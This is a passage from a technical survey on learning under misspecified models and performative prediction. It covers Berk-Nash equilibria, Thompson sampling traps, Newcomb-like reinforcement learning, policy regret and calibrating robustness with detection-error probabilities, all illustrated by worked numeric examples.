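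In one example, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, and customers' valuations are uniform between 3 and 7. The seller thinks they are uniform either from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy, while the two models predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they fit equally well. Price 5 is the only equilibrium, but it is optimal only under the model with the higher range. Eventually, a run of lost sales convinces the seller that the lower range is right, and the seller cuts the price to 4. Three quarters of customers then buy, as the model with the higher range predicts, so the seller soon goes back to 5. The seller returns to 4 infinitely often, though for a shrinking share of the time, even though 4 brings in more revenue, an average of 3 per customer compared with 2.5 at a price of 5.

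Some equilibria are much more stable. If an action is the only optimal one under every belief over the models that best fit the data it produces, an agent whose beliefs start close enough to those models will very probably settle on it. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this holds even for patient agents, and that no other actions are stable in this sense.

A stable action can be a bad one. In another of their examples, an agent chooses an effort level $a$ of 0, 1 or 2, which succeeds with probability 1/12, 1/2 or 9/10. It earns $a$ for a success and pays $a/2$ for the effort, so high effort is best and earns 0.8 on average. The agent believes that the probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, each plus its unknown skill, which lies between −1/4 and 1/4. If it makes no effort, a skill of −1/4 fits best because it matches the true success rate of 1/12. High effort then appears to succeed with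 probability 5/12 and lose 1/6 on average, so the agent never tries it. If the agent's starting belief rules out no skill level in the range, it can get stuck at zero effort forever or settle on high effort, each with positive probability.

A similar problem arises in the two-arm example. Suppose the agent considers only $p=0.4$ and $p=0.7$ for the uncertain arm. If the truth is 0.54, that arm is better than the safe one, but 0.4 fits the data slightly better than 0.7. The agent will therefore eventually abandon the uncertain arm for good, because the safe arm provides no evidence that could change its beliefs. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds however patient the agent is. With a correct model class, by contrast, the chance of abandoning the best arm tends to zero as the agent becomes more patient.

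Proving that actions converge is often difficult, but *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) gives a prediction that holds whether or not they do. The procedure starts with all actions and removes any that is not optimal under any belief that best fits the data from some mix of the remaining actions. It repeats this step until no more actions can be removed. With probability one, every action that the agent takes infinitely often survives, and if only one action survives, the agent's actions converge to it. In the effort example, the procedure removes effort 1, which is not optimal at any skill level, but leaves 0 and 2.

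### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

A Thompson-sampling agent acts on random draws from its posterior, so it keeps exploring while it is uncertain. We might therefore expect it to escape such traps. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) worked out what happens with two arms and two models.

Suppose model A predicts mean rewards of 1 for arm A and 0.4 for arm B, while model B predicts 0.2 and 0.8. Each model favours the arm with its own letter. Rewards have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each pull of an arm changes the log-odds of model A against model B by an average of

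$$\Delta=(m_A-m_B)\Big(g-\frac{m_A+m_B}{2}\Big)$$

where $g$ is the arm's true mean reward and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two models' predictions for that arm. The evidence favours whichever prediction is closer to the truth. Here the midpoint between the predictions is 0.6 for both arms.

| True means (arm A, arm B) | Drift from pulling A | Drift from pulling B | Long-run behaviour | Average loss per round |
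|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 | +0.24 | −0.04 | Locks on to one arm | 0 or 0.2 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | −0.16 | +0.04 | Switches forever | 0.02 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | +0.24 | +0.04 | Settles on arm A | 0 |

When both arms are good, with true means of 0.9 for arm A and 0.7 for arm B, pulling the arm a model recommends tends to raise the agent's belief in that model. Dai and colleagues call this the self-confirming regime. The two effects cancel when the agent gives model A a probability of 1/7. Its belief in model A tends to grow above that point and shrink below it, so the outcome depends on luck in the early rounds. By a diffusion approximation, an agent that starts with even odds has roughly a one in six chance of settling on arm B, the worse arm. If it does, it pulls arm A less often as it becomes more certain of model B, and eventually stops pulling it altogether.

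When both arms are poor, with true means of 0.4 and 0.5, each model loses support whenever the agent follows its recommendation. Belief in model A leads to pulls of arm A, whose disappointing rewards favour model B. The agent then pulls arm B, which also disappoints and so favours model A. In this self-defeating regime, beliefs keep fluctuating however much data the agent collects. In the long run the log-odds can neither rise nor fall on average, so the share $x$ of pulls that go to arm A must satisfy

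$$-0.16\,x+0.04\,(1-x)=0$$

which gives $x=0.2$. The agent pulls the worse arm a fifth of the time forever.

In the self-defeating case, a fifth of the pulls lose 0.1 each, so regret grows by an average of 0.02 a round. In the self-confirming case, it grows by 0.2 a round if the agent settles on arm B, and sublinearly if it settles on arm A. Linear regret here does not contradict the regret bounds for Thompson sampling, because their proofs assume that the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior.

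Dai and colleagues place the self-defeating regime outside the Berk–Nash framework because beliefs never settle. In this example, though, the equilibrium still predicts the correct frequency of pulls. When a fifth of the pulls go to arm A, both models fit equally well, and a 50% belief in each makes the two arms look equally good. An agent that always pulled the arm with the higher forecast would end up pulling arm A just as often, because its log-odds would also have to balance.

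If model A's drift is positive on both arms, as it is when the true means are 0.9 and 0.5, the learner's belief converges to model A from any starting belief that doesn't rule it out. Dai and colleagues call this uniform dominance.

They apply their results to a firm that misjudges how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose sales at price $a$ average $15-a$, but the firm considers only $12-0.5a$ and $8-0.5a$, which both understate the response. The best price is 12 under the first model and 8 under the second. At 12, sales average 3, which is closer to the second model's forecast of 2 than to the first model's 6. At 8, they average 7, which is closer to the first model's 8 than to the second's 4. The firm therefore switches between the two prices forever and spends half its time at each. Its revenue averages 46, compared with 56 if it always charged 8. A firm that overestimates the response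 does not switch forever, but it can settle on the worse price.

With more models, a balance among all of them becomes unlikely. Dai and colleagues show that if the drifts are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, $M$ models can all balance with probability $2^{1-M}$, or about 0.2% for ten models. The agent then usually discards most of its models, though it may keep switching among the rest.

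### When a wrong model does no harm

A wrong model is harmless if the agent ends up believing a model under which the right action is best. With models A and B above, this always happens under uniform dominance, because model A dominates only if arm A's mean is above 0.6 and arm B's is below 0.6. Other pairs of models don't guarantee this. Suppose we raise model B's prediction for arm B to 1.2, and the true means are 0.65 for arm A and 0.75 for arm B. Model A is now closer to the truth on both arms, so the agent settles on arm A and earns 0.1 less per round than it would from arm B.

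Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, prove that if the model class contains the true model and the data identify it whatever the agent does, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy, even when actions affect future states. They also show how an agent can go wrong by leaving a state out of its model. In their example, high effort at a task always succeeds but has a cost, while low effort succeeds more often after a success than after a failure, but the agent thinks that previous results do not matter.

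Suppose a success is worth 1, high effort costs 0.4, and low effort succeeds with probability 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. The best policy is to choose high effort only after failures, which earns about 0.77 a round. In equilibrium, the agent chooses low effort five sixths of the time, after successes and failures alike, and believes that low effort succeeds 60% of the time. This belief matches low effort's average success rate, but the agent earns only 0.6 a round, the same as if it always chose high effort.

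A tiny error can do great harm if the agent stops collecting informative data. Esponda and Pouzo describe an example by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii, in which an agent tries to learn its own ability. The chance of good news is the agent's effort times its ability, plus a base rate. Suppose ability is either 0.2 or 0.6, and the base rate is 0.31 but the agent thinks it is 0.30. As the agent becomes more certain of its ability, it has less to learn and makes less effort. Once effort falls below 0.025, an ability of 0.6 fits the data better than 0.2 even if 0.2 is correct, because it accounts for some of the extra good news produced by the higher base rate. An agent with low ability therefore ends up convinced that its ability is high. This happens however small the error in the base rate, because effort falls towards zero as the agent becomes certain.

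### What an agent can check

Dai and colleagues suggest that a firm first check whether its demand models have different optimal prices, and then find out which model fits the data best at each of those prices. For models A and B, this means comparing each arm's average reward with 0.6. Distinguishing a mean of 0.5 from 0.6 by two standard errors takes about 400 pulls. An agent with that much data on both arms could almost ignore its models and compare the arms directly. The check is more useful when there are many possible prices but few models, because the firm needs data only at the models' optimal prices.

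Two other warning signs are beliefs that keep swinging after thousands of observations and forecasts that are right on average but wrong for particular actions, as with the monopolist. An agent can monitor both without knowing the truth.

An agent cannot detect some errors from the data it collects. The agent stuck at zero effort predicts a success rate of 1/12, which is exactly right. Esponda and Pouzo show that overconfidence can have the same effect. In their model, a worker's output is the sum of ability and effort, multiplied by an unknown return. Suppose ability and the return are both 1, effort $a$ costs $a^2/2$, and the worker believes that ability is 2. A worker who starts with the correct belief about the return chooses the optimal effort, 1, and expects an output of 3. Output averages only 2, so the worker concludes that the return must be about 2/3 and makes less effort. This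 continues until effort reaches 0.62, where the worker's forecast of 1.62 equals the average output.

To find such errors, the agent has to try actions that look worse under its model. In the zero-effort trap, ten attempts at high effort would typically produce nine successes, while the model predicts about four. If the model were right, the probability of nine or more successes would be only about 0.2%. The agent expects to lose about 1.7 units of reward in total over these ten attempts, but if it discovered its mistake, it would gain 0.8 per round from then on. An agent that trusts its model class has no reason to make these attempts, but a designer can build them in.

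Most of the evidence for these results is mathematical. Dai and colleagues describe their paper as primarily theoretical and illustrate it with simulations. Fudenberg and colleagues cite studies that use misspecified learning to explain how people respond to tax changes and why populism recurs. If a wrong model reproduces people's behaviour, that is some evidence that they hold it, but a different mistake could produce the same behaviour. The tax survey that Lanzani discusses provides more direct evidence, because it measured what people believed as well as what they did. None of this shows how often deployed learning algorithms settle on a bad action or keep switching. A company could check its own system by recording the model's forecast and the result for each action, and by occasionally choosing an action at random.

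## When the data depend on the agent's own policy

The monopolist in the pricing example saw sales only at the prices it charged, but customers' response to each price never changed. It could therefore have learned the true demand by charging each price for a while and averaging the sales. This method can fail when the environment responds to the policy itself.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of an autonomous car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the experiment will probably favour careful driving. But if thousands of cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys are then slower and less safe than the experiment suggested, because it measured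 only the effect of driving carefully for a day and not the effect of having a reputation for it.

*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes a case without this problem. If the agent's model can represent the true dynamics and every policy keeps visiting every state, changing the policy affects only how often the agent sees each transition, so its model converges to the same limit under every policy.

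### The best policy is not the stable one

In the policy-dependent version of the two-arm example, where $p=0.7-0.3q$ and $q$ is the probability of pulling the uncertain arm, the expected reward per round is

$$0.5(1-q)+q(0.7-0.3q)=0.5+0.2q-0.3q^2$$

| $q$ | $p$ | Reward per round | Better arm at this $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.500 | uncertain |
| 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.533 | uncertain |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.500 | neither |
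| 1 | 0.4 | 0.400 | safe |

The best policy is $q=1/3$. But under that policy the uncertain arm yields 0.1 more than the safe one, so an agent that takes $p$ as fixed will pull the uncertain arm more often. If the agent changes its policy in small steps, it stops at $q=2/3$, where both arms yield the same reward. Its average reward is then 0.5, the same as if it pulled only the safe arm.

An agent that fully retrains on its latest data does worse. While it plays the safe arm, a few test pulls show $p$ at about 0.7, so the agent switches completely to the uncertain arm. Then $p$ falls to 0.4 and the agent switches back. It alternates forever and averages 0.45.

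Testing a new policy before adopting it doesn't help if the test uses the current environment. While the agent follows $q=1/3$, the candidate $q=2/3$ scores 0.567, compared with 0.533 for the current policy, but it earns only 0.5 once the agent adopts it. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) studies this problem in AI agents that repeatedly replace themselves with supposedly better versions, where even a fixed external verifier can select the wrong update.

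### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a data point $z$. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the data it brings about itself:

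$$\theta_{O}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively stable model only has to be the best model for the data it brings about:

$$\theta_{S}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining a stable model returns the same model.

In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, people belong to group $X=1$ or $X=-1$. The model predicts an outcome with probability $0.5+\theta X$, and the true probability is $0.5+(0.2+0.2\,\theta)X$. Each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $0.2+0.2\,\theta$, so $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The optimal value is 1/3, which gives a mean squared error of 0.183, compared with 0.188 at 0.25. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, but it also moves their true probabilities further from 0.5, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.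 A forecaster can therefore lower its error by changing people's outcomes, whether or not the change is good for them.

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges. It uses three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data.
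- $\gamma$ is the least curvature the loss has as a function of the parameters.

Retraining two models leaves them at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as before. When this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Otherwise it may never converge. With a linear loss, which has no curvature, retraining can jump between two extremes no matter how weakly the data respond to the model. The two-arm agent has the same problem, because its reward at a fixed $p$ is linear in $q$.

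Retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining converges to the only stable model, and that model has the highest loss of all.

### Stability through randomisation

If the environment's response has jumps, there may be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions a real case from Wisconsin, where schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

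A stable model can also be very hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ rises slightly above 1, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An efficient algorithm is therefore unlikely to exist.

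Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the learner pick at random from several models. They prove that if a learner's average regret tends to zero, a random choice among all the models it has used becomes stable, however the environment responds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that under the older conditions on curvature and sensitivity, a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model.

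We can see what this means for the two-arm agent by comparing it with a policy that always uses $q=2/3$. At the same $p$, that policy would earn more by

$$\big(\tfrac23-q\big)(p-0.5)=0.3\big(\tfrac23-q\big)^2$$

This is positive unless $q=2/3$. A low-regret learner such as Exp3 must therefore stay close to $q=2/3$ almost all the time, and earns about 0.5. Its regret guarantee holds, but it earns 0.033 less per round than the best policy.

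### Performative reinforcement learning

In a decision process, the policy can change the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) introduced this setting in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* and proved that retraining converges if the agent subtracts a large enough penalty from its reward. The penalty grows as the policy concentrates on fewer states and actions, which adds curvature that the objective otherwise lacks.

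In the two-arm example, the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(q^2+(1-q)^2\big)$. With $\lambda=0.2$, an agent that starts at $q=0$ moves to 1, 0.25, 0.81 and 0.39, and eventually settles at 0.57, where it earns 0.516. This policy earns more than the unpenalised stable policy only because the penalty pulls the policy toward an even mix, which happens to be closer to the best policy in this example.

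Their theorem can require a penalty so large that the agent would practically ignore its reward. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of 0.001, it requires $\lambda$ to be about 7,600, although the total discounted reward is at most 10. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller penalty may work.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) aims for the optimal policy instead. Its algorithm tries slightly different policies, compares the rewards each actually earns, and moves in the better direction. In the two-arm example, $q=0.45$ earns 0.529 and $q=0.55$ earns 0.519, so the agent would lower $q$. Chen and Huang prove that this takes polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and a bonus for random behaviour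 outweighs the environment's response. The policy is then optimal for the reward with the bonus included. The comparisons also need a lot of data, with about 20,000 rounds under each of those two values of $q$ to distinguish them by two standard errors.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a stable mixture of policies always exists in decision processes too. The answer depends on which alternatives the mixture is compared with. Suppose an agent must pass two gates and goes left or right at each. In one world only left is safe, in the other only right is, and a wrong choice is fatal. The environment always produces the world in which the current policy does worse. An agent that alternates between policies just to either side of an even mix meets each world half the time and survives about a quarter of its attempts. The mixture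 is stable against changes at a single gate, because they would not raise average survival. It is not stable against changes at both gates, because always going left would raise survival to a half if each world still appeared half the time.

The agent's mixture is therefore locally stable but not globally stable. Mandal proves that no mixture is globally stable in problems of this kind. However, an agent that adopted "always left" would face only the world where left is fatal. Global stability compares a policy with alternatives without accounting for how those alternatives would change the environment, so failing the test does not mean that a better policy exists.

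Local stability requires no assumption about how the environment responds. Mandal's algorithm gives each action in each state a weight, and raises the weight faster for actions with high value in states the agent often visits. With ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the possible gain falls to 1, a tenth of the maximum total reward, after about 35,000 changes of policy. That many changes may be practical in a simulation, but not for a policy that a company announces to its customers.

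For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities stay within a distance $\epsilon_P$ of some fixed model. A gap of up to $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$ may then remain, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon_P=0.01$ this bound is 9, nearly the whole range of possible rewards. Mandal's lower bound for learners with limited data is only about 0.01 at these values, so the real gap may be much smaller. If only the rewards respond to the policy, as in the two-arm example, there is no such gap.

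### Newcomb's problem as a learning problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1,000 and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

Bell and colleagues generalise this to Newcomb-like decision processes, in which rewards and transitions can depend directly on the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with probability $x$, where $x$ is the agent's own probability of one-boxing, and the other box contains 5. One-boxing then pays $10x$ on average and two-boxing pays $10x+5$. The policy as a whole earns

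$$x\cdot 10x+(1-x)(10x+5)=5+5x$$

so the best policy is always to one-box, which earns 10. Yet at every $x$, two-boxing pays 5 more.

A value-learning agent estimates each action's value and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and its policy converges, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning it uses only actions that are optimal in the environment the policy itself creates. If the agent kept using a worse action, its estimates would eventually reveal this and it would stop. The only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is to two-box, which earns 5. An agent that stops exploring can keep one-boxing, but only because it lacks the data that would make it switch.

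The only ratifiable policy in the two-arm example is $q=2/3$. An agent that chooses the arm with the higher estimated value, except for occasional random exploration, never mixes in this proportion, so its policy cannot converge. Suppose it estimates the uncertain arm's value by averaging the rewards from all pulls of that arm. While the agent mostly plays the safe arm, an exploratory pull of the uncertain arm gives about 0.7, which can push the average above 0.5. The agent then switches to the uncertain arm, which now gives 0.4, and about two pulls bring the average back below 0.5. As the agent explores less, it plays the safe arm almost all the time, and its average reward is about 0.5.

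Softmax agents can settle on a mixed policy. They choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, and they become greedier over time. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of "Death in Damascus", in which the agent picks a city and Death, who can predict the agent's policy, tries to pick the same one. If the agents became greedy slowly enough, they reliably learned the best policy, which was also the only ratifiable one. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even these agents cannot converge. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, agents that explored at random kept changing their preferred action, in cycles that grew longer over time.

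These results depend on what the predictor can foresee. If it predicts each action rather than the agent's action probabilities, and is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is followed by more money on average. The problem is then an ordinary decision process, and an ordinary learner will discover that one-boxing earns more.

### The infra-Bayesian experiment

Aryal and colleagues gave their infra-Bayesian agent a version with \$1 in the transparent box and either \$10 or nothing in the opaque one:

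| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

The predictor reads the agent's policy. If its accuracy is $\alpha$ and the agent one-boxes with probability $x$, it predicts one-boxing with probability $(2\alpha-1)x+(1-\alpha)$. The expected reward is

$$10\big[(2\alpha-1)x+1-\alpha\big]+1-x$$

This rises with $x$ if $10(2\alpha-1)>1$, so one-boxing is best when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. At $\alpha=0.9$, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2. The agent found the best policy at every accuracy that Aryal and colleagues tested.

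However, the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and rule, and it learned nothing during the experiment. Its worst-case reasoning made no difference because there was no ambiguity. It succeeded because it compared whole policies using a formula that included each policy's effect on the prediction. A Bayesian agent with the same formula and list of policies would have made the same choices.

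### What causal and evidential decision theorists would say

Aryal and colleagues argue that in Newcomb's problem, an agent using causal decision theory takes both boxes and misses the large reward, while an agent using evidential decision theory takes only one box but gets the causal structure wrong. Defenders of both theories would describe the case differently.

A causal decision theorist ranks actions by what they would cause. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes yields \$1 more whatever the opaque box contains. On this account, one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards their disposition, even though two-boxing is the better act. The same theorist would advise adopting a one-boxing policy before the prediction, since this would cause the predictor to fill the box. In Aryal and colleagues' experiment, the predictor reads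 the policy after the agent selects it, so causal reasoning about which policy to choose also favours one-boxing.

Evidential decision theorists rank actions by how good it would be to learn that they had taken them. With an accurate predictor, one-boxing is evidence that the box is full. They know that the act does not fill the box, but they deny that this matters. Critics reply with cases such as a gene that causes both a harmless habit and a disease. Giving up the habit would be good news about the gene but would not prevent the disease. A common defence is that agents who already know their inclinations learn nothing more about their genes from their actions.

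*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses another proposal, that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its control. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent, one decision then determines both the prediction and the action.

For the two-arm agent, much of this dispute is about what the agent is choosing. If $p$ is already fixed and the agent is choosing a single pull, it should take whichever arm is better at that $p$. If it is choosing a policy and $p$ will respond to that policy, it should choose $q=1/3$. Similarly, a learner that assigns values to actions can converge only to ratifiable policies, while one that assigns values to policies can find the best of those it tries.

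### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that ordinary regret relies on an impossible comparison, in which the environment reacts to what the agent did while the agent secretly does something else. If $f_t$ gives the reward in round $t$ as a function of all the actions $X_1,\dots,X_t$ so far, their alternative, policy regret, is

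$$\max_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]$$

The first sum is what the agent would have earned if it had always played $y$ and the environment had responded to that.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment. Suppose an environment gives no reward forever if the agent's first pull was the uncertain arm, and a reward of 1 per round otherwise. An agent that picks its first arm by coin toss loses half the available reward on average. Its ordinary regret is zero, because both arms give the same reward after the first round.

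Learning is possible if the environment's response depends only on the agent's last $m$ actions. The agent repeats each action for a block of rounds much longer than $m$. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the environment responds as if the agent had always played that action, so the average reward over the block is close to what the agent would have received by always playing it. If a standard bandit algorithm chooses the action for each block, policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

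Their benchmark contains only constant actions, and the best of these in the two-arm example is the safe arm, which earns 0.5. The agent can do better by treating policies as the arms of a larger bandit. Among the eleven policies $q=0,\,0.1,\dots,1$, the best is $q=0.3$, which earns 0.533. If $p$ responds immediately, the earlier regret bound for Exp3 guarantees an average of about 0.526 over a million rounds.

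This guarantee requires $p$ to respond to the policy currently in use. A predictor that observes only the learning algorithm, and not which of the eleven policies it has drawn, responds to the overall probability of a pull. Then $p$ is the same for all eleven policies, and comparing them again favours whichever arm looks better. An agent can avoid this by announcing each policy and keeping it long enough for others to react.

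Treating policies as arms also becomes impractical over many steps, because there are too many policies to try. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) prove in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* that even against an opponent with a short memory and a fixed way of responding, policy regret must in general grow with the number of policies. They recover a bound of order $\sqrt T$ by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. That assumption is plausible for taxpayers reacting to a slightly higher rate, but not for the schools' cutoff.

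### Which views can handle it

Whether an agent copes with the two-arm example depends less on its attitude to uncertainty than on whether its hypotheses and choices are about policies:

| Agent | Long-run reward per round |
|---|---|
| Retrains fully on its latest data | 0.45 |
| Maxmin over $p$ from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Low ordinary regret | 0.5 |
| Low policy regret over the eleven policies | about 0.533 |
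| Bayesian or infra-Bayesian, chooses a policy and knows the rule for $p$ | 0.533 |

The maxmin agent is safe here because its interval contains every value $p$ can take, whatever causes $p$ to change. Robust control treats the response to the agent's policy as one more model error, so the agent cannot exploit it.

A Bayesian agent whose model class includes lines of the form $p=a-bq$ could learn the slope to within about 0.02 by pulling the uncertain arm about 2,500 times at each of $q=0.2$ and $q=0.8$. But real responses may be delayed, uneven or deliberately misleading. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could specify the response only partly, for example as $p \ge 0.65-0.3q$. The best guarantee under this hypothesis is about 0.519, at $q=1/4$. Aryal and colleagues' experiment does not test whether an agent can learn such a hypothesis, so the obvious next step is to repeat it with an agent that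 does not know the predictor's rule.

Other open questions are about people, such as how strongly and how quickly they respond to a policy. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish effects on a sample, such as an app's existing users, from effects on everyone who might use it. In the worst case, the sample behaves as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so small trials can mislead. For autonomous cars, a better experiment would assign a driving style to a whole city and wait for other drivers to get used to it before comparing journey times and accidents with those in other cities.

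## How cautious to be, and what caution costs

Every cautious rule requires someone to choose either the size of a set of models, such as the maxmin agent's interval for $p$, or the weight of a penalty on models far from the nominal one. If the set is too small, it may leave out the true model, and then the guarantee fails. If it is too large, the agent gives up reward to guard against things that never happen.

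### Letting data set the size

The most common choice is a confidence region, which a statistical procedure makes large enough to contain the truth in, say, 95% of cases. If $p$ is fixed and $n$ pulls of the uncertain arm have an average reward of $\bar r$, an approximate 95% interval for $p$ is

$$\bar r\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\bar r(1-\bar r)}{n}}$$

If the uncertain arm's average stays at 0.55, this interval runs from 0.40 to 0.70 after 42 pulls and from 0.45 to 0.65 after 100. Its lower end rises above the safe arm's 0.5 after about 380 pulls, and a maxmin agent would then switch to the uncertain arm. At 99% confidence, the agent would switch after about 660 pulls.

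But a maxmin agent that starts with the range from 0.4 to 0.7 never pulls the uncertain arm, so it never gets these data. If $p$ is 0.55, it forgoes an average of 0.05 a round forever. And if an unknown process can reset $p$ every round, no number of pulls can rule out a value of 0.4 in the next round.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) build the set from a Bayesian posterior. Their agent adds models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds $\beta$, and applies the maxmin rule to those. Suppose it considers values of $p$ from 0.40 to 0.70 in steps of 0.05, with equal prior weights, and sees 55 successes in 100 pulls. At $\beta=0.4$ it keeps only 0.55 and pulls the uncertain arm, while at $\beta=0.95$ it keeps the five values from 0.45 to 0.65 and pulls the safe arm.

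Confidence regions and credible sets measure uncertainty within the model class. In the drift example, the agent's margin of error was below 0.01 when its estimate was wrong by 0.1, so neither kind of set would have contained the true value.

### Detection-error probabilities

Penalties are harder to choose, because the right $\lambda$ depends on the units of reward. Economists interpret a penalty by asking how hard it would be to tell the nominal model from the resulting worst-case model using data. Suppose a statistician has $T$ observations and picks whichever model makes them more probable. The detection-error probability is the chance that this choice is wrong, averaged over the cases where each model produced the data. At 50%, the data cannot distinguish the models. If it is near zero, the statistician would almost certainly have detected the worst-case model if it were true, so the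 agent has little reason to fear it.

The designer picks a detection-error probability and derives the penalty from it. The QuantEcon online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* calls 10% a conservative level. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) recommend this method for keeping the amount of robustness empirically plausible.

If the noise is normal and the worst case shifts its mean by $w$ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio has mean $\pm w^2T/2$ and variance $w^2T$. The statistician errs when it has the wrong sign, which happens with probability

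$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|w|\sqrt T}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The table applies this approximation to the uncertain arm, with a nominal $p$ of 0.55 and a detection-error probability of 10%. The agent trusts the safe arm's 0.5.

| Pulls on record | Worst-case $p$ | Matching $\lambda$ | Value with a set that ends at the worst case | Value with the penalty |
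|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 400 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 1,600 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The agent with a penalty needs about 160 recorded pulls to prefer the uncertain arm and the agent with a set needs about 650, so at 400 pulls the first takes the uncertain arm while the second stays on the safe one. In the multiplier formula, nature's penalty counts towards the option's value and offsets about half of the shift. QuantEcon finds the same factor of two in a model of consumers, where those with a hard limit on model error would give up twice as much log consumption to be free of model uncertainty as those with the matching penalty.

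Calibrating this way removes the problem of units. If every reward is five times larger, the matching $\lambda$ is one-fifth as large and the agent's choice stays the same. It also makes different models comparable. QuantEcon compares two models of US consumption, one in which shocks last forever and one in which they fade. With 235 quarters of data, a detection-error probability of 10% corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 34 in the first model and 168 in the second, although the degree of doubt is the same.

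Hansen and Sargent's original method finds a separate worst case for each decision. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) instead uses detection errors to set a single size of misspecification for the whole model, so that statisticians can compare different estimators on the same terms. It recommends using diagnostic checks to look for large errors in the model and robust methods to protect against those too small to detect.

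An error that is hard to detect can still do a lot of damage. With a detection-error probability of 10% and 235 quarters of data, the worst case lowers consumption growth by about 0.08 percentage points a quarter, but if shocks last forever, this leaves consumption about 18% lower after 60 years. The calculation also assumes that the error was present throughout the past data. Hansen and Sargent treat misspecification as something the agent cannot learn, because future errors may differ from past ones. Past data cannot reveal an error that has not yet begun, so a detection-error probability gives no reason to rule out such an error.

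### Optimism for exploring, pessimism for fixed data

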